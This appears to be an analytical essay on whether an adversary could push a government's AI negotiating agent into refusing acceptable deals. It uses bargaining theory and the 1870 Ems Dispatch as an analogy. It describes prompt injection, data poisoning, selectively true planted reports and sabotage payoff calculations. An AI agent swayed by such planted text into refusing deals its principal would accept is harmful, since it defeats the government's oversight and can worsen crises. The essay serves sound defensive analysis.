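# Diplomatic Negotiation by AI Agents: Could an Adversary Push the Other Side's AI into a Hardline Stance?

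## What delegating a negotiation to an AI agent involves

Diplomatic negotiation by AI agents is the use of artificial intelligence to prepare or conduct talks between states. So far, foreign ministries have used AI almost entirely for preparation, such as summarising documents, drafting texts and rehearsing arguments, and people still conduct the talks. AI agents already bargain with one another in commerce and in experiments, and some analysts expect them to open diplomatic talks as well.

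If governments come to rely on AI agents to negotiate, their rivals will have a reason to interfere with those agents. A rival could manipulate an agent into conceding too much. Less obviously, it could manipulate the agent into refusing compromises that the agent's own government would accept, so that talks fail and a crisis the two sides could have settled gets worse. How realistic this second danger is depends partly on how the technology works and partly on how much governments let it do.

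### Models, agents and mandates

AI negotiating agents run on language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies to whatever a user types. A model's answer depends on the patterns it learned in training and on the text it is given at the time. An outsider who wants to change the answer has to influence either the training or that text.

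Most diplomats who use a model use it as a chatbot. Pérez-Hernández, in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, describes the routine from a diplomat's own experience. The diplomat pastes in a draft resolution, asks for a summary and closes the tab, and the model does nothing more until asked again. An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, reading messages and documents and acting on them. Pérez-Hernández's example is an agent that follows six committees at once, notes which delegations changed their wording in yesterday's debate, and has an analysis ready in the morning without being asked. He also imagines agents that play other delegations, so a negotiator can test a phrase on them before using it in the negotiation.

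An agent's operator gives it a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it reads anything from the other side. A negotiating agent's prompt might name the government it works for, the tone to take and the facts to keep secret. Mark Freeman, who directs the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a think tank on conflict resolution, told a Geneva panel that the system prompts of general-purpose models urgently needed adjusting for mediators, according to IFIT's *Rewiring Diplomacy* (2025).

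In diplomacy, the principal is the government, or the official acting for it, on whose behalf an agent negotiates. The mandate is the principal's instructions to its negotiator, which set out the aims, the limits and what the negotiator may concede. Ambassadors have worked under mandates for centuries, but an AI agent receives both its mandate and the other side's messages as text, and the model has to keep the two apart.

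The limits in a mandate usually rest on a reservation point, which is the worst deal a party would still prefer to no deal. Suppose two governments are negotiating how far one will pull its artillery back from a ceasefire line. The government demanding the withdrawal asks for 30 kilometres but would accept 15 rather than let the talks collapse. The other government offers 5 but would go to 20 if pressed. Both prefer any distance between 15 and 20 kilometres to no deal, so that range is their zone of agreement. Neither government knows the other's reservation point, and each has good reason to hide its own, which is one reason talks can fail even when a zone of agreement exists.

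If something leads an AI agent negotiating the demand for withdrawal to hold out for 25 kilometres, it will refuse every deal the other side could accept. It will still be within its mandate if the mandate says only that it must not settle for less than 15. Principals write limits mainly to stop their negotiators from giving away too much, so an agent that refuses too much can stay within those limits even as the talks break down.

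### Three degrees of delegation

How much damage a manipulated AI could do depends on how much authority the principal has delegated to it. In *Automatic Diplomatic*, Selvaradov (2023) adapts the car industry's levels of self-driving to describe five levels of delegation. Level 1 is a "co-pilot" that drafts correspondence or devises strategies at a diplomat's request. Level 2 automates particular tasks, such as negotiating a prisoner exchange. At Level 3 the AI runs peacetime diplomacy under human oversight, choosing from a menu that people have drawn up, such as doing nothing, expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions. At Level 4 the AI is no longer limited to a menu, and at Level 5 it can also declare war.

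That scale measures how much of foreign policy the AI covers. For manipulation, it matters more where a person stands between the model and the other side. Three arrangements differ in this respect. In advisory use, the AI advises and drafts but never communicates with the other side. With approved messages, the AI conducts the exchange, but a person approves each message before it goes out. In bargaining alone, the AI makes and answers offers by itself within a mandate.

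When an AI only advises officials, an adversary doesn't converse with it. The adversary can only influence the material the model reads: official statements, state media, news reports, the draft texts the adversary proposes in the talks, and perhaps some of the model's training documents. Any effect on the negotiation then depends on an official, who can ignore the advice. But the official may not remember which assumptions in a briefing came from the AI, and people are known to rely too heavily on machine advice.

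When an official approves each of the AI's replies, the adversary's own words still go straight into the model every round. Unlike planting documents, this gives the adversary feedback, so it can try one wording, see the reply, and try another. The official can veto any reply but reviews them one at a time, and each refusal may look sensible by itself. Someone therefore has to review the whole exchange and ask why a long series of sensible refusals has produced no progress.

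An adversary can reach an agent that bargains alone through the same channels, with no human in between. The mandate is then the main restraint, perhaps backed by ordinary software that blocks any deal below the reservation point. As the artillery example suggests, such a block stops an agent from conceding too much but not from conceding too little. A principal could order the agent to report every offer within its limits, which would help considerably if the principal thought of it beforehand and the agent recognised such offers when they arrived.

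Whatever the degree of delegation, an adversary cannot change the system prompt or the model itself through ordinary messages. Changing them requires a break-in, an insider or a compromised supplier. An adversary who manages this can affect a purely advisory system as thoroughly as one that negotiates alone, although a person still decides whether to act on the advisory system's advice.

### What governments do now

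The US State Department has given nearly its whole diplomatic workforce access to a chatbot, StateChat. The department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), published in July, describes how it built the tool. IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026) reports the playbook's main figures: more than 62,000 users by June 2026, in 98 per cent of American diplomatic posts. It also reports that the tool gives access to sensitive but unclassified material, including internal cables, the formal reports diplomats send home. Diplomats use StateChat mostly for clerical work. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* justifies an $18.2 million investment by saying that diplomats spend too much of their day on research and drafting cables.

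Even so, governments build their positions partly from cables. The playbook describes a future in which a diplomat drafts a cable on visa policy while one agent flags the relevant guidance, another checks related cables and a third suggests formatting, all without being asked. If one of these agents picked the wrong precedents, the slant would enter American policy several steps before any negotiation began. Checking AI output can also be slow. In the department's own survey, 90 per cent of regular users reported saving time, but among those who did not, one of the leading complaints was that verifying the output took longer than doing the job by hand.

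AI agents will not make foreign policy decisions for the State Department, according to Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, in FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on 'high-volume workflows'* (2026). She said agents might help to stress-test a policy, but employees will be responsible for whatever results from an agent's actions. In April 2026 she said agents were at "an exploration stage", and her main example of a promising use was moving diplomats' households between postings. The department's 2025 inventory of AI uses listed no tool explicitly as an agent, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to 'roll out agentic AI'*. The closest the department has come to using AI in negotiation may be in training. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) reports that ten teams of American diplomats spent six hours at a hackathon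 building AI tools, including custom chatbots for negotiation training.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and built his own agent. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*, Balakrishnan (2026) told an audience of programmers in May that it runs on a small hobbyist computer two or three years old and that he talks to it through WhatsApp. He assembled it from NanoClaw, an open-source agent program short enough for him to read, and a memory system that he fills with speeches and transcripts, many of them his own. He was visiting twelve countries that month and wanted to be able to look up any fact about any of them, wherever he was. He also has it write first drafts of speeches, including the one he gave that day.

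Balakrishnan answered the security question by saying that he loads only published material. Anyone who hacked the system, he said, would get his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy. This protects secrets, but it does much less against an adversary who wants to alter what the minister reads, since outsiders can publish material too. He is better protected by the fact that he picks the documents himself and already knows many of them because he was the speaker. He told the audience that a person in authority can delegate work but not accountability. Nothing in his speech suggests that the agent deals with other governments.

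Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, has described the use closest to the feared case. According to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, he told a conference in Moscow on 27 November 2026 that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations". He said the user describes a possible diplomatic agreement to the model, gets its response, and then asks how the agreement could "better reflect Russia's stance" and argue more strongly for Russia's concerns. He named no particular talks, and it is unclear which model he meant. He praised Russian models, but АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) notes that he had earlier described discussing Russia with Grok, an American model.

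Here an official close to a head of state describes asking an AI to move a draft agreement towards his own side. Negotiators normally want this, and nobody has suggested that an outsider tampered with the answers. But tampering would be especially hard to notice in this setting. If the model returned a text somewhat more demanding than Russia's interests warranted, the user would have no obvious reason for suspicion, because he had just asked for a stronger one. Vedomosti's *Дмитриев* (2026) reports that Dmitriev also said one cannot rely on AI alone and must always check its answers. It adds that Putin had warned a day earlier against the "thoughtless delegation" of authority to AI.

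Two American research projects outside government study negotiation itself. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has Pentagon funding to test how AI might handle questions of war and peace. According to CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, the lab's programme on ending the war in Ukraine, called Strategic Headwinds, combines surveys of experts with an AI model trained on past peace negotiations. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the lab, says in WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* that his researchers started with hundreds of peace treaties, added news articles setting out each side's negotiating stance, and had the model look for areas where the two sides might agree.

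CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* lists retrieval-augmented generation among the techniques that can refine a general-purpose model for this kind of work. With this technique, software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The paper stresses that the quality of the data matters as much as the model. This is a particular concern for a peace program because the warring parties, or media loyal to them, produce much of the news about their own negotiating stances. A party that wanted to look immovable could say so often in public, and a program relying on press reports might infer that no deal was available. Choosing sources carefully reduces this risk. The most likely result would be a mediator with a wrong picture of the parties, rather than a government whose own position has hardened.

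The other project is MOVE 37, which Harvard's Belfer Center presented at a conference in India in February 2026. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises the session. The Harvard team plans tools for each stage of a negotiation, including research agents, software to validate sources, live transcription and translation, dashboards that track each party's position, and "sandboxes" for testing strategy. Charlie Posniak, one of its researchers, said that language models are too opaque to provide the accountability that high-stakes talks require. He also listed three technical problems, including how to handle parties who deliberately misrepresent themselves. The panel agreed that human authority must stay central. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* likewise presents the CSIS lab's tools as a way to widen the options in a negotiation without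 replacing human judgment.

None of this amounts to an AI bargaining alone for a state. These sources contain no public record of a government allowing that, though a state could be doing more in secret. Selvaradov, writing in April 2023, found that the only systems publicly known to be in use were Level 1, including an application of IBM's Watson to trade negotiations. Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, lists more tasks, including stress-testing negotiating arguments and studying counterparts' biographies, but similarly concludes that AI remains a tool in diplomats' hands.

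Some people expect AI to take on more of the negotiating itself. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told WBHM that AIs might eventually start a negotiation and leave human negotiators to "hash out the final pieces". Slunkin imagines two agents, each representing one side, running thousands of simulated talks to find the most effective moves. Others doubt that AI will go so far, including the columnist Karishma Vaswani, who wrote in The Korea Herald that no serious diplomat would bet on an AI system to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine. For now, the concern about an adversary pushing an AI into a hardline stance applies mainly to advisory use, where the adversary has the fewest ways to interfere and a person still decides.

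### Who has warned about manipulation

Selvaradov argued in 2023 that diplomatic AIs "would inevitably be a target for manipulation or reverse engineering", because giving an AI access to a state's diplomatic and economic resources gives hostile governments and other groups new ways to attack. Selvaradov feared this would expand cyberwarfare in the "Gray Zone" short of open conflict, where rules are vague and the risk of escalation is high.

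Gerald McMahon considered a related possibility in the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* in May 2024. If foreign ministries build AI replicas of rival leaders to predict what those leaders will do, the leaders will want to become unpredictable again. They might restrict the data available about themselves, add noise to the public record, or even accept short-term losses to "scramble the algorithm". These tactics manipulate a rival's AI through open behaviour, without hacking. However, they are meant to conceal the leaders' plans by causing wrong guesses, which could make the other side too trusting as easily as too tough.

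More recent warnings mention specific techniques. At the MOVE 37 session, an adviser to Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative asked how the builders would guard against data poisoning (planting material in a model's training data or reference sources to change its later behaviour) and prompt injection (text that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction). Gabriela Ramos, formerly of UNESCO, said the builders would have to keep validating their sources and testing the system against known facts. Asha Hemrajani, a security researcher in Singapore, told Vaswani that AI systems in diplomacy are "vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, which could lead to strategic miscalculations". The security technologist Bruce Schneier has warned about hacked government AI more generally.

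Selvaradov, McMahon and Hemrajani all stop short of claiming that an adversary would push a rival's AI into a hardline stance. A strategic miscalculation might mean refusing a good offer, but it might equally mean accepting a bad one or misreading a troop movement. The hardline worry therefore needs its own argument, beyond the general case that AI agents could miscalculate.

### The argument in six premises

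That argument is more demanding than it sounds, because all six of its steps must hold. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 per cent (0.8⁶).

1. A government lets an AI shape its negotiating position. Dmitriev's remarks suggest that this already happens in the form of advice. The further a government goes towards letting an AI bargain alone, the more weight the premise can bear.

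2. Some adversary gains if that position hardens. This is less obvious than it may seem, because a negotiator normally wants the other side to soften.

3. The adversary can influence the AI, whether through messages, through documents or by tampering with the system itself.

4. The influence can harden the AI's position, and not merely soften or confuse it. Proof that someone can trick an AI into a bad bargain does not show that they could trick it into refusing a good one.

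5. The government does not correct the change in time. An official who reads the advice, notices that it has turned strangely stubborn and overrules it has broken the chain.

6. The harder position worsens the crisis. Some talks survive a stubborn negotiator, and some crises end for reasons that have little to do with the talks.

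## What counts as a hardline stance, and when it is manipulated

In the six-step argument, a negotiator takes a hardline stance by refusing deals inside the zone of agreement, or by conceding so slowly that the two sides never reach one. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people call a negotiator "hardline" for asking a lot, replying slowly or being rude. To tell whether an agent has taken a hardline stance, we need to know roughly where the zone lies. Political scientists have a standard way of working that out for two states that might go to war.

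### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when they could agree beforehand on whatever result the war would produce and avoid its costs. He treated war as a gamble that is costly to both sides. Let the whole prize be worth 1, let p be the chance that state A wins, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to each side. Fighting is worth p − c_A to A, so A will accept any share larger than that. Fighting is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B will accept any deal that gives A less than p + c_B. The deals between p − c_A and p + c_B are the zone of agreement, which Fearon calls the "bargaining range". Its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war.

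In Fearon's illustration, two evenly matched states dispute $100, and a war costs each of them $20. Suppose instead that one side is stronger, and that states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A expects to get 60 and B 40, and each loses 10. War is therefore worth 50 to A, which accepts any share of 50 or more. It is worth 30 to B, which accepts any split that leaves A 70 or less. Both sides prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

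Suppose A's agent refuses anything below 75. B would get at most 25 by agreeing and expects 30 from fighting, so no deal is possible, even though A's government would have accepted many deals that B would also have accepted. If war follows, A can expect 50, whereas a deal in the middle of the range would have given it 60.

The range does not always exist. Fearon assumes that the states do not enjoy gambling, and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. France and Prussia, for example, could hardly have shared the throne of Spain by alternating kings. The range can also disappear because of what the states believe. If both states in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would expect $80 from war, and no split could satisfy them both. When there is no range, an agent that rejects every offer is representing its state properly.

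### Recognising a hardline stance

The best evidence is the list of offers an agent has turned down. A's government can use this list without knowing B's limit, because B would accept the terms of any offer it makes sincerely. Any such offer above 50 that A's agent refuses was therefore a deal inside the zone. One refusal proves little, because the agent may be holding out for more. Refusals of 55, 62 and 68 before the talks collapsed are much stronger evidence.

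The government does have to include everything it cares about when it sets its reservation point. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022) points out that a party may prefer to walk away even when the issue on the table leaves room for a deal, for instance because it wants a reputation for toughness in later talks. If A values that reputation at 15, its real reservation point is 65, and an agent that refuses 60 is serving it well.

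Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, scores AI agents on this principle. The agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for individuals, and the correct outcome is a deal within the mandate if one exists and no deal otherwise. To check the test, Liu also ran a simple program that never conceded. The other side walked away in 97 per cent of scenarios, and the program succeeded in 13 per cent, mostly those in which no deal was the correct outcome. The 97 per cent is weak evidence of how a government would react, because Liu had scripted the other side to leave after repeated impossible demands. Liu's loyalty check, like the limits in most mandates, detects only deals that concede too much, so the check on outcomes is needed to catch a program that accepts nothing.

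An agent can also wreck talks by conceding throughout but leaving most of its concessions until late. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard formula in which a negotiator has used up a share t^k of its room to concede once a fraction t of the time has passed. Suppose A's agent opens at 90, may go down to 50, and has k = 5. Halfway through the talks it has given up about 3 per cent of its 40 points and still asks for nearly 89. It reaches 70, the most B can accept, after 87 per cent of the time. If B gives up before then, the talks fail even though the agent had authority to settle. In the experiment reported in *A deep dive into distributive concession making and the likelihood of impasses*, participants broke off talks more often when the researchers' confederate conceded less value, partly because it made them angry.

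Pace alone can mislead, though, because a seller can score as rigid and still settle for the lowest price it can accept. Shah and colleagues propose a Concession-Rigidity Index, which is high when a negotiator makes its concessions in a short burst and holds its position the rest of the time. (They also describe it as the fraction of turns without a concession, which is a different quantity.) They compared people with four small OpenAI models, now outdated, in negotiations over the price of a house. The seller could accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. GPT-4o-mini was a slightly more rigid seller than the humans, at 0.74 against 0.72, but its median sale price was only $225,000, while the humans' was $230,000.

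Added demands are easier to overlook. If A's agent accepts 60 and then attaches a condition that reduces B's share by 15, B is left with 25, just as if the agent had demanded 75. A government that looks only at the 60 would think its agent had been reasonable.

### Firmness, stalling and hostile language

Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, pooled 34 studies and found that "hardline" strategies won better economic results than soft ones, particularly when negotiators knew the bargaining zone. They use "hardline" for tough bargaining in general. Toughness that ends in a better deal, such as opening at 85 and settling at 67, is better called "firmness".

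Firmness and a hardline stance can begin with the same demand. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, combined 90 studies and found that ambitious first offers improved the final deal by more than one standard deviation but also led to more impasses. An agent that opens at 85 risks an impasse, but it becomes hardline only if it fails to come down in time. Laboratory studies probably understate this risk. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched more than 175 negotiation exercises of the kind researchers use and found 3,055 words suggesting agreement and 232 suggesting impasse. They also argue that the zone of possible agreement in many exercises is far wider than in real negotiations, which makes a deal easier to reach.

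Stalling looks like a hardline stance to the other side, but the staller has a different aim. In *False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013), 19 pairs of students negotiated a government grant for a company. Some of the company's negotiators learned that a more generous official would soon take over, so they gained by prolonging the talks without signing. Only 22 per cent of their talks ended in a deal, against 90 per cent for the sincere negotiators. They took longer to reply, made their first offers later, cited seven times as many invented constraints, and finished by asking for $333 million where the sincere ones asked for $231 million. They also talked more about cooperation, and their opponents did not notice the difference. The sample is small, but it shows why behaviour alone cannot identify a hardline stance. These stallers preferred waiting to any deal then available,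 so for the moment there was no zone of agreement. An AI agent that behaved the same way for a government that wanted to sign would be taking a hardline stance.

Hostile language is also a poor guide to the feared hardline stance, which depends on the terms an agent will accept. A summary of research from HKUST (2022), a university in Hong Kong, separates the economic side of a negotiator's behaviour, such as the reservation price and first offer, from a warm or tough style of communication. In one of the experiments, which Advisory Board (2019) describes, a buyer sent 775 people selling smartphones the same price demand in either friendly or firm wording. An AI agent can write insulting messages and still settle at 55, or thank its counterpart warmly in every round and never move from 75.

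### Why a government might want an agent that cannot concede

Governments sometimes have good reason to send an inflexible negotiator. If a negotiator is free to concede, the other side can wait for the concession. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagines a buyer whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months. The seller, who knows this, must take $16,000 or lose the sale, even if the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer.

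The same logic applies to A and B. If A sends an agent fixed at 68, B gets 32 by agreeing and 30 by fighting, so B agrees. A gets 8 points more than if it had met B in the middle. If the agent is fixed at 75, B would get only 25 by agreeing, so it fights, and A's expected result falls to 50.

A cannot see exactly where B's limit lies. If B would lose only 5 by fighting, it would expect 35 from a war and would reject any deal that gave A more than 65, so even the agent fixed at 68 would cause a war. Suppose A could count on 60 from ordinary bargaining. Sending the agent fixed at 68 then makes sense only if A thinks B is more than about 56 per cent likely to accept, since 68q + 50(1 − q) exceeds 60 only when q, the chance of acceptance, is above 10/18.

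The tactic has other limits. B has to know that A's agent cannot move. Otherwise, as Schelling puts it, the principal has made "a needless surrender of flexibility". B can also use the same tactic. If B sends an agent that will never let A have more than 55, and A's agent is fixed at 68, the two will never agree, although both governments would have accepted 60.

AI makes this kind of commitment easy to arrange, because a firm can instruct its agent to bargain as though delay cost less than it does. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between AI agents. The experiment's design explained some of the variation in how the two sides split the gains, and the patience written into the prompts accounted for 90 per cent of that explained variation. Both agents knew the figures, so Schelling's visibility condition held. The agents reached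 a deal 98.9 per cent of the time, but they took about three rounds where theory predicted just over one, and the delay used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains. Nobody tampered with these agents, but if a few words in a prompt can make an agent hold out for longer, an outsider who changed those words could have the same effect.

Some principals may want a rigid agent to keep the negotiation calm. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they did so through a programmed agent. It suggests that delegating commits people to their instructions, because they cannot change course in anger halfway through.

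### A test for manipulation

If A's agent is stuck at 75, the number alone does not reveal whether anyone interfered with it. The government may have tried Schelling's tactic and misjudged B. A manipulated hard line is a hardline stance that meets three further conditions, which gives a test with four parts:

1. The agent refuses deals that its principal prefers to no deal, or concedes too slowly to reach one.
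2. The principal did not choose this stance.
3. The principal would reject it on learning how it arose.
4. An outsider brought it about on purpose.

A government that deliberately sends an inflexible agent will usually want the other side to know, whereas a manipulator needs to hide the manipulation from the agent's own government. So one warning sign of manipulation is that a government is surprised by its own agent's position.

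The test is harder to apply when the outsider tells the truth. Suppose a third state that would gain from failed talks sends A a genuine report that B is secretly rearming, and A's agent starts refusing 60 after reading it. If A's ministers would also refuse 60 after reading the report, knowing who sent it and why, then A's reservation point has moved and the agent is following it. But suppose the sender also withheld five reassuring reports. Misleading people with true statements is common enough in negotiation that researchers have named it "paltering". If the ministers would accept 60 again once they learned of the omission, the hard line was manipulated, even though every sentence the agent read was true. A may never find out what the sender left out.

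A deliberately hawkish mandate does not count as manipulation, even if it demands 75 and leads to war, because the government chose it. Vague mandates are harder to judge. If the agent is told only to concede nothing important, and text planted by an outsider moves it from 68 to 75, the government chose a tough agent but not this position. The government could show this more easily if it had written down its limit and the reasons for it. Governments are also divided, and a defence minister might welcome a stance that the foreign minister would reject, so the test has to be applied to whoever has authority over the mandate.

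An agent may also take a hardline stance through its own mistake, for example by treating its opening demand as its minimum. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "specification-execution gap" between what a principal has committed to and how its agent interprets that commitment. The paper is concerned with deceptive bargaining, but the same gap could make an agent stubborn. This is a malfunction, however much damage it does, unless an adversary finds the flaw and deliberately triggers it, which makes it manipulation. Investigators could rerun the agent several times without the adversary's material. If it still refuses 60, that material probably wasn't the cause.

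Provocation means hardening an opponent through openly sent threats, insults or deadlines, and it affects people too. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators gave up money to punish an angry counterpart. Suppose B insults A to harden A's position, and A's agent moves from 60 to 75. The new stance is A's own if its ministers read the insult and back the refusal, but it was manipulated if they would have ignored the insult and taken 60, even though B acted openly.

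If a human ambassador would also have walked out, that verdict still stands, but using an AI made the outcome no worse. An experiment that provokes only AI agents, with no human negotiators for comparison, therefore cannot measure how much danger the AI adds.

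## Why an adversary might want the other side to harden

A government that gained some control over its rival's negotiating AI would normally use it to win concessions. In the example of states A and B, if B got A's agent to accept the least A's government would accept, B would get 50 of the 100 at stake without a war. If B instead made the agent insist on 75, B would be left with the 30 it expects from fighting. On these figures, B would be 20 worse off if it hardened A's agent than if it softened it.

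The second premise therefore needs an adversary that gains something from the failure itself, and there are several candidates.

### Who gains from a stubborn opponent

A state may want a war, or more time to prepare for one, but need the other side to take the blame. Other governments consider who is to blame when they decide whom to arm, trade with or join. A state that breaks off talks itself may have to fight alone.

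A state may also want to separate its rival from the rival's allies, even if it doesn't want a war. Suppose A depends on weapons from two allies, which will keep supplying them only while A negotiates in good faith. If A's agent turns down offers of 55, then 62, then 68, B can publish them and let the allies conclude that A is prolonging the conflict, so B would want the refusals to continue for months.

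A third state may be worse off if A and B make peace, perhaps because it sells arms to one of them or because peace would free A's army to threaten it. A's concessions would go to B, so the third state would gain nothing from making A more willing to concede.

The saboteur may also be a faction inside A's own government. *Les origines de la débâcle de 1870* (Garrote, 2021) describes Napoleon III going to war with Prussia partly because his entourage saw a chance to shore up his autocratic rule at home. A faction like this might already have access to the agent's system prompt.

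Violent movements sometimes want a harsher opponent because harshness brings them recruits. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, describe groups that goad a government into military action that harms civilians, so that moderates turn against the government. In their example, when the Basque separatist group ETA carried out attacks, the Spanish government repressed the Basque community, which mobilised many people who did not condone the attacks. They add that a government too committed to the rule of law to retaliate indiscriminately is a poor target for this strategy.

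### When sabotage pays

For a state at the table, sabotage has to beat the deal it gives up. Suppose ordinary bargaining would end in the middle of the bargaining range, with 60 for A and 40 for B. B expects 30 from war. Let g be what B gains if others blame A for the failure, q the chance that someone exposes B's manipulation, and c what exposure would cost B. Sabotage then pays when

30 + g − qc > 40.

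With g = 20 and c = 30, B can expect 42.5 from sabotage if the chance of exposure is 25 per cent, which is better than taking the deal. At 50 per cent B can expect only 35, so it should take the deal. The two options are equal when the chance of exposure is one in three. If g is 10 or less, sabotage is never better than the deal, even when B is certain to get away with it.

B cannot get the same result by refusing to sign. If it walked out openly, nobody would blame A, so B would forfeit g and get 30. It could instead make a demand that A was bound to reject, but other governments can recognise such a demand and blame B. B needs A to turn down terms that outsiders consider fair.

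The condition above assumes that B keeps g even after exposure, which favours B. But other governments would probably stop blaming A once they learned that B had tampered with A's agent. B would then collect g only if it escaped exposure, and its expected result would be 30 + (1 − q)g − qc. With the same g and c, the break-even chance of exposure falls from one in three to one in five. At a 25 per cent chance of exposure, B can expect 37.5, which is worse than the deal.

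B should also compare sabotage with softening A's agent. If B could push the agent down to 50, B would get 50, minus the same expected loss from exposure. Sabotage is better than softening only if g is above 20, a fifth of the whole prize.

Softening may be harder to achieve, though, because most safeguards are designed to prevent it. Ministers will also read a treaty before signing it, which gives them a chance to catch a bad concession, but a refusal produces no treaty for them to check. If A's safeguards reliably stopped its agent from going below 60, B would gain nothing by softening it, and sabotage would again need a g of only a little over 10.

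The third state's calculation is simpler because it has no deal to give up. If peace between A and B would leave it 20 worse off and exposure would leave it 30 worse off, reliable sabotage is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below two in three. With these numbers, the third state would accept a much larger risk than B would. But the numbers are invented, and a real government would have to guess at g. Prussia's gain from being attacked in 1870, for example, was allies.

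### The Ems Dispatch

In the summer of 1870 Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern-Sigmaringen, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia, accepted an offer of the Spanish throne. The French foreign minister, the duc de Gramont, told the British ambassador that France would go to war rather than let a Hohenzollern reign in Madrid. Leopold's father then withdrew the candidacy on his behalf. This gave France what it had asked for, but Gramont still instructed his ambassador, Count Benedetti, to get the king's promise that he would never again consent to such a candidacy.

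Benedetti put this to the king on 13 July on the promenade in the spa town of Ems, and the king refused. Heinrich Abeken, an official with the king, telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, who ran Prussia's foreign policy from Berlin. The king let Bismarck decide whether to publish the news.

*Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)* prints Abeken's telegram next to the version Bismarck released. In Abeken's telegram, the king explains that nobody can take on such an obligation for all time and that he had not yet received any news of the withdrawal himself. After a message from Leopold's father arrived, the king decided, partly because of Benedetti's demand, not to see Benedetti again. He sent an adjutant to tell Benedetti that the message confirmed what he had already heard from Paris and that the king had nothing further to say.

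Bismarck cut the king's reasons, the message and the confirmation. In his version, the ambassador makes a demand, and the king "thereupon" refuses to receive him again and sends word that he has nothing more to say. Bismarck also removed some of the sharpest language, including Abeken's statements that Benedetti "intercepted" the king and pressed him "most insistently", and that the king had answered "somewhat severely". The published text still came across as far more insulting.

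Bismarck described the evening in a memoir passage reprinted as *Bismarck Remembers the Evening the Ems Dispatch was Edited (July 13, 1870)*. He was dining with the war minister, Roon, and the chief of staff, Moltke, who were so dejected by the telegram that they stopped eating. He asked Moltke whether the army was ready, and Moltke saw no advantage in waiting. Bismarck then struck out words without adding any. He attributed the effect to the form of his version, which made the matter look settled, while Abeken's would have read as part of a negotiation still under way. He told his guests that the text would act like "a red rag upon the Gallic bull", and that it was important "that we should be the party attacked".

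The news reached Paris just as tempers were cooling. According to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, read the House of Lords a despatch from Lord Lyons, his ambassador in Paris. Lyons reported that during the night of 13 July influential French ministers were speaking more peacefully and hopes of avoiding war had risen, but by morning "all was changed". The French chargé d'affaires in Berlin had telegraphed the story as it appeared in the *North German Gazette*, a newspaper close to the Prussian government.

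A mistranslation made it worse. In German an *Adjutant* is a senior aide-de-camp, but the French news agency left the word untranslated, and in French it means a non-commissioned officer. The king appeared to have sent someone little better than a sergeant to dismiss the emperor's ambassador. By Friday 15 July Paris was "avowedly wild for war", as The Spectator reported the next day, and troops had orders to move to the north-east frontier. The French legislature voted overwhelmingly to fund a war, and France declared it on 19 July.

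The blame also fell on France, as Bismarck wanted. The same issue of The Spectator, a London weekly, thought Benedetti had deliberately breached etiquette on his government's instructions. The south German states, which did not belong to Prussia's North German Confederation, joined the war on Prussia's side and in January 1871 entered a new German Empire under its king. Prussia might well have lost these allies if it had attacked first. The manipulation did Bismarck little harm, because his own account of the editing appeared only in 1898. For an adversary considering a similar tactic, exposure matters only if it comes in time to change what other governments do.

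People have argued ever since about how much the edited telegram mattered. In the same Lords debate, the Earl of Malmesbury said the incident had very little to do with the outcome, because both nations had almost decided to fight each other some day. Granville thought no one could say whether they would have avoided war without it. Lyons's private letters contain evidence for both sides. On 10 July, three days before the telegram, he warned that the French might pick a quarrel over the form of the withdrawal, or find some other pretext, even if the prince gave way. On 31 July he wrote that the French government's final declaration would have allowed for mediation by a congress if the *Gazette* article had not convinced ministers that Bismarck had decided on war.

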